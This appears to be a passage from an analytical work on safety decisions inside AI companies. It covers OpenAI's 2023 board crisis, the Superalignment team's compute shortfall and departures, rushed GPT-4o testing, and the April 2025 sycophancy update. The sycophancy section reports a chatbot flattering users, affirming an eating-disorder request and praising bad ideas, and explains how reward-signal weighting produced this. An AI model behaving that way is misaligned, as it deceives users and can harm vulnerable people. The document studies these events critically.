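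He may still have thought Altman was dishonest. He confirmed under oath that he had written the memo and that it had expressed his view at the time. He denied having worried about his own equity, though his lawyers would not let him say what it was worth. He still owned a stake in OpenAI in 2025, and it had grown in value since he left, so he had some reason to speak kindly of the company.

It is less clear that Murati changed sides. She had given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022 that described "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing, and a year later she passed Sutskever the screenshots. Yet The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling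 apart". She described her concerns as "completely management related", so she may have wanted Altman to manage better rather than be fired.

In her video testimony, Toner said that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially added to its concerns, and that after the dismissal Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not seem to understand that she herself had a pivotal role in legitimizing the decision.

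If Murati had told the staff on Friday that many of the complaints were hers, some might have hesitated to sign the letter demanding that the directors resign. Instead they heard a vague accusation from four directors, two of whom few staff probably knew well, and then saw Murati's name at the top of the letter. Secrecy had protected the board's plan from Altman, but it also meant that the board had not secured Murati's support, which it needed more than any other executive's.

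Allison and Halperin thought senior officials cared above all about the health of their organization. Sutskever and Murati fit this description quite well. Both had serious complaints about Altman but put them aside when OpenAI seemed unlikely to survive without him.

### Was it safety against product?

There is evidence for the safety reading. Sutskever's memo and Toner's complaints both covered how Altman had described OpenAI's safety procedures. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever's doubts grew as he became convinced that the company was nearing AGI. He told another director at the time that he did not think Altman was the person "who should have his finger on the button." The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* summarizes a 2024 Economist article in which Toner and McCauley argued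 that Altman's personality made him the wrong leader for a company with such potential influence. OpenAI's new board denied their accusations.

In 2023 the directors cited Sam Altman's lack of candour as their reason for removing him, and their later testimony was consistent with that. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley also testified about the decision, and Bloomberg Government attributes the same account to the former directors.

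The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion after starting work in December 2023, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons, and Taylor said they had acted in good faith.

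The review has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the safety complaints. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman. The summary suited the new board because it indicated that the old board had not fired Altman over a dangerous product. But it also cleared the old directors of hiding their motives, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

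The lack of any proposed pause counts more heavily against the safety reading. There is no request from the directors to delay training, internal use or a release in the board's announcement, the testimony or the WilmerHale summary. The directors also chose Murati as interim chief executive and praised her leadership of research, product and safety, when a board that wanted to restrain the product side could have found a more obvious candidate.

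The staff did not split into safety and product camps either. By Monday night, all but 23 of the 770 employees had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so unless OpenAI's safety staff were all among those 23, some of them had signed it.

The WilmerHale finding and Toner's account can be reconciled. A director can believe that every current product is safe and still be alarmed if the chief executive misdescribes how the company checks them, because she will have to rely on him to tell her whether a later, much more capable model has passed its tests. Toner's complaint was about oversight, and her examples included safety reviews. Altman told the court in May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

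### Authority over a person and authority over a model

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, although his conduct did not require it. The board therefore had the legal right to dismiss him on Friday and to refuse to reinstate him on Tuesday. But to keep the company running, it needed staff who were willing to work for his successor. The directors had expected Altman's removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also faulted them for acting hastily, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

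Of the six predictions, *Exit* gets its clearest support here, since a mass threat to leave defeated a board with undisputed legal authority. The case also supports *Dependence*, because OpenAI could find new directors within days but could not have replaced its researchers or Microsoft's computers. It fits *Default* less well. After Friday, Altman would stay dismissed unless the board changed its mind, so inaction favoured the directors, yet they lost. The letter had changed the result of inaction, because the staff would go to Microsoft if the board did nothing.

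A dispute over a dangerous model could go differently. In 2023 the directors had no test result to show the staff, and they gave no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. If evaluators had found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, many of the employees who signed in support of Altman might have sided with the board. A delay of a few weeks is also easier for employees to accept than the loss of a leader they trust. But the financial pressure might have been similar if the delay had threatened the share sale. The dismissal pushed the sale into 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News.

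Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also added three directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Toner still gives the same reason for her vote. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, she said that the directors had not been getting the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. She thinks hardly anyone now controls the leading AI companies. She wants them to disclose what they are doing and how they make decisions, and to let independent auditors test whether their claims are true.

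## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the promised computing power and the departures from safety teams

In July 2023, four months before its board dismissed Altman, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and formed a new team to lead the work. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI was moving the other members to different groups. People who knew the team said it had never received most of the promised computing power.

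### What the promise left open

OpenAI called the team Superalignment. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's existing alignment group (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The usual alignment method depends on people judging what a model does, so it stops working once they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The team gave itself four years to find a better method. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run that system on vast amounts of computing power. It also planned to train some models to misbehave, to see whether it could detect them with its tests. This work needed many GPUs, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models.

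Leike said that 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the announcement was ambiguous about how much computing power this meant and who would get it.

In the summary at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI introduced the new team and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers probably took "this effort" to mean the team. In the body, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

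The promise covered only computing power "secured to date", so it would not grow when OpenAI bought more chips. The computing power was due "over the next four years", with no schedule within that period. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said its members never learned whether they would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

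A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and doubled its supply annually, to 200, 400 and then 800.

| Reading of the promise | Share of first year's supply | Share of fourth year's supply | Share of all four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
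| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until the summer of 2026 without breaking its promise. A researcher who felt cheated in 2024 could not have proved it before the four-year period ended in 2027.

### The refused requests

Kahn's account comes from about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They said OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget rounds, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December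 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

By her own account, Murati had insisted on a safety review for a model that Altman said was exempt. Her part in refusing chips to safety researchers looks inconsistent with that, but a review delayed one launch, while chips for Superalignment had to come from other projects, and Murati was responsible for research and product as well as safety.

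Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after voting to dismiss Altman, and he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over its computing allocation. Another source said the shortage had begun long before the crisis. Kahn doesn't report how often other teams' requests were refused, so Superalignment may not have been the only team short of computing power.

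OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's questions. On the day the article appeared, OpenAI said in a safety update that this kind of work "has always happened across OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2024). Two months later, five senators asked whether the company would keep the 20 percent promise and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety research (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep the promise over several years. NDTV reported that Altman had posted that the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

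OpenAI's 2023 text gives this some support, because it did not reserve all the computing power for one team. Kahn's sources therefore don't prove that the company broke its promise. But Altman's version is much broader than the original promise, which was about controlling superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. If computing power for that existing work counts too, the company could have met much of its target with work it would have done anyway.

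### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation on 14 May 2024, the day after it launched its GPT-4o model. Leike posted "I resigned" the next day and explained why on 17 May. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point" (Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

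Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by asking the employees he was leaving behind to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and said he was counting on them to change the culture.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It told reporters that it had begun integrating the team more closely with its research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, managers had started to break up the team before its leaders' resignations became public, and the resignations can't fully explain its end. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models already in development more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

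Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, had given notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She wrote on X that she had decided independently but shared their concerns. Her other concerns included how OpenAI made decisions, whether it enforced its own policies, and how its technology might affect inequality and the environment. Her posts suggest that the safety side was not a single faction with a single grievance. Leike wanted chips for long-term research, while many of Krueger's concerns resembled those of Google's ethics staff.

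John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over Leike's role and had left by August. That month Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left (Fortune (2024)). He had an interest in making the departures look numerous, but the article names eight people, including Schulman, who left shortly before the May resignations began or after. Many of the new hires came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had more often come from AI research or safety (Fortune (2024)). This hiring could shift the balance inside the company even if no safety researcher resigned.

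### What leavers had to sign

People who left OpenAI had to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. According to Kahn, it let OpenAI take back vested equity, meaning shares already earned, from anyone who criticized the company in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI had told employees that they would also lose this equity if they refused to sign. The share sale that the board crisis had endangered shows how much money this could involve.

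After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the terms for current and former employees. Altman repeated this in an August post that appears in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024).

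The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. A researcher deciding whether to describe a rushed safety test has to weigh the chance of losing a large sum against the uncertain benefit of speaking up. Nobody can count the people who kept quiet for this reason. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity.

The senators also asked about employees being blocked from selling their shares in a "tender offer", an organized sale like the one in 2023. An employee who keeps her shares can still lose out this way. Kwon told them OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both parties had agreed not to disparage each other. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman separately about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (Grassley (2024)).

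These terms add to the damage that *Exit* predicts from a few departures, because an employee who is barred from speaking after leaving takes information out of the company's internal debates without passing it on to anyone else.

### One week to test GPT-4o

Another safety team at OpenAI, the preparedness team, soon supported Leike's complaint about shiny products. This team ran the tests required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on which measured capabilities require which safeguards. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework.

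OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post (July 2024, carried by the Sun Journal) that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Testers did the evaluations in one week, despite employees' complaints.

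A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the week was enough. His team had prepared by doing practice runs and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time for analysis. Lindsey Held, speaking for OpenAI, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. She said it had at first held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

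The two accounts match on most of the facts but differ on whether a week was long enough. The critics had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they worried about the precedent, as Campbell did in her testimony about the India test. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

The representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a bad result easier for the product side to accept, since it would lose only the difference between the two versions. But the plan was designed for a clear result. If a test was inconclusive, the evaluators needed more time, and the fixed date left them very little.

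By the time testing began, the *default* was to launch, as it had been at Google after the Bard announcement. OpenAI did not need the consent of the Safety Advisory Group either, which OpenAI (2025) describes as making recommendations to leadership. It is hard to call the decision to hold back some features a *compromise*, even though it looks like a partial delay, because no account mentions anyone on the safety side asking to postpone the launch.

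### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI Readiness, resigned after more than six years at the company. His team had studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for much more capable AI, and he had advised the executives and the board. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave reasons quite different from Leike's.

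He wanted to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to review its researchers' publications, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and for people to see him that way. Policymakers often dismiss warnings about rapid progress as hype when they come from the industry, and he hoped they would take the same warnings more seriously from an independent researcher. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

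Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction. He also encouraged others to work at OpenAI, especially on safety and security, because there was so little regulation that many important decisions were up to the people who worked there.

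Brundage's departure was not a protest like Leike's, but it had a similar effect on his team. OpenAI moved the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the rest of AGI Readiness among other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage and would later testify about the India test, left the following month. She told colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside.

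### What each departure takes away

Superalignment was the kind of long-term research group that Hickson's theory predicts will be weak. It brought in no revenue, so it had to ask each quarter for chips that other groups could use for something OpenAI would soon sell. Inaction also hurt the team, because a flex request produced no extra chips unless somebody approved it. This fits *Dependence* much better than anything at Google does.

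The team's main source of strength was Sutskever, a founder who could argue with other senior people as an equal, so his departure weakened it more than the loss of one researcher out of 25 would suggest. Losing someone that influential is unusual, and most people who left in 2024 had far less influence. Their departures also mattered, because they left fewer people who might notice a problem and object.

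Suppose each member of a safety team has a 10 percent chance of noticing a skipped test and reporting it, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*q* = 1 − 0.9^*n*.

That comes to 93 percent for a team of 25, 72 percent for 12, and 41 percent for 5. In the example about the India test, a company had a reason to accept a review only if *q* × *c* ≥ *d*, where *c* was its loss if someone found out and *d* was the delay. For a 6-week review, the loss from being found out must equal at least about 6.5 weeks of delay with 25 people watching, but nearly 15 weeks with 5.

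If the most determined critics leave first, as Hirschman warned, *q* falls faster than this. But the calculation applies only to people who leave the company altogether, and OpenAI reassigned most of the Superalignment team. Those researchers could still notice problems, perhaps more easily from inside a product or research group.

People who leave can make up for some of this by raising *c*. Leike's posts and the press reports on OpenAI's separation agreements embarrassed the company enough to bring questions from senators and an apology from Altman, and employees got rid of a bad contract. But none of this brought back the team or produced a schedule for the promised 20 percent of computing power. The 2024 resignations also came one or a few at a time, over most of a year. No group of safety staff publicly threatened to leave unless something changed, as nearly the whole company had in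 November 2023. Leike explained what was wrong after he had resigned, when he could no longer use the threat of leaving as leverage.

Staying also had limits. The people who described the GPT-4o tests had first complained inside the company, but OpenAI still launched the model on schedule. OpenAI promised more time for later tests, and the preparedness team said it was rethinking its whole approach. It isn't clear how much of that came from the internal complaints and how much from a reporter's questions. Employees who stayed could at least see whether OpenAI kept the promise. Brundage acknowledged that by leaving he would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but he thought enough was public for the arguments he wanted to make.

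### Whether the separate team was a mistake

Some people who care about safety thought OpenAI was right to end the arrangement. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a problem, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Merging the team with the rest of research could also let safety researchers see problems early, the same advantage as placing reviewers in Microsoft's product teams. Drezner's doubts about the influence of insulated groups also support merging, but Superalignment was not insulated enough even to survive, because it never controlled its own computing budget.

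Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, was much harsher. He wrote that people who gather around a belief in some "impending Great Evil" grow more extreme until they become toxic to their employer, are marginalized, and leave. The Decoder doubted this because Schulman, OpenAI's choice to replace Leike, also thought AGI might be possible within years. Someone who believed that could hardly regard the team's subject as a delusion. LeCun's theory also doesn't fit Krueger and Brundage well, since neither left over fears of an imminent catastrophe.

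The case for merging depends on what happens afterwards. The Information itself thought the critics had reason to be sceptical because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but Altman and the three other directors on it made up half of the board. The company later made the committee independent of him.

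OpenAI said the work continued in other teams. By 2025 it described separate groups that researched how to make models follow human intent, wrote its usage policies and monitored its products. That description fits either a successful merger or a company that had kept the safety work closest to its products and cut back the rest. An outsider would need to know how many people still worked on controlling far more capable systems, and how much computing power they got, to tell which had happened. OpenAI gave neither figure in its replies to the senators, and the share of computing power that went to safety was still in dispute in 2026.

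Brundage handed some of the AGI Readiness team's projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a Mission Alignment team to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI later disbanded that team too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company moved the team's seven employees to other groups and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

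## OpenAI, April 2025: testers' doubts against user metrics in the GPT-4o update

In May 2024, OpenAI had allowed one week for safety tests on GPT-4o. Eleven months later it updated the model, by then the default in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days because the chatbot flattered people excessively. Some of the staff who tested the update had felt that something was wrong, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it.

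### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to tell people what pleases them, even when it is false or harmful. After the April update, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

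OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, is the fullest account of how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

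The April update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours the candid answer when

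0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*,

which means that *w* must be below one third. Now suppose *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2 to it. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both the flattering answer wins. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would not notice the problem.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. They also brought what one person who worked on the model called a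 "wow" increase in daily users. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

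In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who was head of ChatGPT by 2025, said this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. Employees could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and the company promoted those figures at staff meetings.

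HH still had to go through a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to a new version at length and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

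OpenAI described a vaguer objection, saying that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, it said, though some thought the model felt "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not name it in its test findings. The difference matters because leaders could dismiss general unease about tone more easily than a breach of the company's own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had already ruled out sycophancy. As Fortune pointed out, it said that the assistant was there to help users, "not flatter them".

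OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results in its other tests. It launched the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the final decision or mentions a tester asking for a delay of a specific length.

The Model Behavior team was an unusual member of the safety side because its members clearly cared about the product. Over several years, they had helped turn a stiff chatbot into a warm one that people enjoyed using.

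### Why the number won

The product side could cite users' return rate, which OpenAI had tracked for about two years. Managers understood what a higher rate meant and could use it to compare HH with the other candidates. The testers' judgement had no agreed scale and no level that counted as a failure. To side with them, a leader would have had to tell the engineers that a large project must wait because the model felt slightly off. Allison thought that people who admit doubt lose to people who don't, and the testers had only their doubts to offer.

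A test for sycophancy might have given the testers a number to set against the user metrics. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own but had not made it part of the launch process. OpenAI's safety researchers had also studied emotional reliance with a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024 they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it was a reason not to treat every additional daily visit as a success.

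The A/B test was also badly suited to settling this particular disagreement, because people often like flattery. Suppose leaders initially think there is a 20 percent chance that an update is too sycophantic. Suppose also that sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests 90 percent of the time, and sound ones 60 percent. After a good result, the chance that the update is too sycophantic is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27 percent.

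In this example, a good A/B result should make the leaders slightly more suspicious of the update. If testers feel something is off in 70 percent of sycophantic updates and 20 percent of sound ones, whatever the A/B test found, then an objection from them raises the chance that the update is sycophantic to about 57 percent. The A/B result may still show that the update is useful in other ways, but it gives no reason to dismiss the objection.

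The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests override the vibe checks, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and in its account it didn't report how often testers had disliked an update that turned out fine. If testers object to half of all sound updates, the 57 percent in the example falls to about 34 percent. The testers had also helped to create the old tone, so they may have tended to dislike any change to it.

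### Four days in public

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users started complaining at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with a user's messages, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

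This supports the *Shock* prediction, since public ridicule did in two days what the testers had failed to do before the launch. But the complaints also contained new evidence, because leaders who had heard that HH felt slightly off could now read many examples of what it did.

OpenAI restored a version from late March known as GG. Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It therefore removed the most sycophantic version but left hundreds of millions of people using another that Altman had criticized.

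The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises. That spring, the company could notice within a weekend that users were mocking the chatbot, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress and had no comparable way to notice that someone was slowly losing touch with reality.

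### Behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch

On 2 May OpenAI announced that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch. It promised to act on testers' judgements even when A/B tests looked good.

| Part of the launch review | In April 2025 | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for misuse by malicious users | Could block a launch | Could block a launch |
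| Tests for deception and false statements | Mostly tracked progress | Could block a launch |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the review | Part of the review |
| Hands-on testers' judgement of behaviour | Advice | Could block a launch |
| Approval of the model's behaviour | No explicit step | Explicit for each launch |

This changed the action channel in two ways. In April, an update that had passed its safety tests and pleased users would launch unless leaders chose to withhold it. Under the new rule, somebody also had to approve the update's behaviour before launch. Testers also no longer had to express their judgement as a number for it to count as a reason to stop.

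But OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval. If it comes from the leaders who want to launch, the testers can still only advise.

In August 2025 OpenAI also moved the testers' Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger Post Training group, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. That group improves models after their initial training, so the testers could now object before a candidate like HH existed. But they also reported to the manager responsible for those improvements, much as Microsoft's reviewers had moved closer to the products they reviewed.

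### The rule in later launches

OpenAI began measuring sycophancy before launches, which gave anyone who objected to a flattering model a figure to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, while the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

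In October OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard safety checks. The next month it launched GPT-5.1, although some results had got worse. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and compare versions of the faster model, with higher scores being better.

| Test | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1, November |
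|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

These tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. In small tests with real users, the new model seemed slightly better than the October version on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep investigating.

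The launch did not break the rule, which did not require OpenAI to stop a release over every lower score. Leaders may have considered the decline and decided it was small enough. But the addendum doesn't say what score would have blocked the launch, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the results could have been before OpenAI stopped it. Neither the GPT-5 card nor this addendum mentions a launch that OpenAI delayed or blocked over behaviour. This is weak evidence that it never did so, because companies publish such documents for models they release.

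The pressure to attract users continued. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had contributed to the sycophancy. Low reports that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That month executives also overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it. Their request was about quality, so it wasn't a test of the new rule, but staff had again asked for more time and been refused.

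### When a company can take a release back

In April, the product side could argue that OpenAI could release the update, watch what happened and restore an older version if necessary. That argument would not work for a catastrophic risk. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model would not take back the instructions. OpenAI made a similar distinction, saying that it tested extensively for known severe dangers before launch, while real-world use helped it notice subtle changes in tone.

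The two sides' bargaining positions can be reversed in a dispute over catastrophic risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, the safety side has an agreed measure, and the product side may have to argue that a bad result is misleading. But if leaders reject a warning about a catastrophe, they can't count on two days of harmless public ridicule to change their minds, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

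A chatbot's personality proved harder to withdraw than it had looked in April. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Vocal customers, who had pushed for less flattery in April, were now defending a model known for it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and that some users were trying to keep it by building their own versions.

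## Anthropic, 2022 to 2026: a written promise to pause, its removal and a six-week delay

At Google and OpenAI, people who wanted a delay usually had to persuade executives who wanted to launch. Anthropic's executives had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not careful enough. If winning a pause depends mainly on who runs the company, safety staff should find it easiest to win one at Anthropic.

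### The people who left

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela president. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the founders hadn't felt that OpenAI's leaders were "taking these things seriously". He called the years since they left almost a side-by-side experiment. As an example of Anthropic's caution, he said it had held back its first Claude model in 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

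That account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and the decision it describes reflects well on his company. Anthropic also had no chatbot on the market in 2022, so a delay didn't upset customers or cause it to miss a sales forecast.

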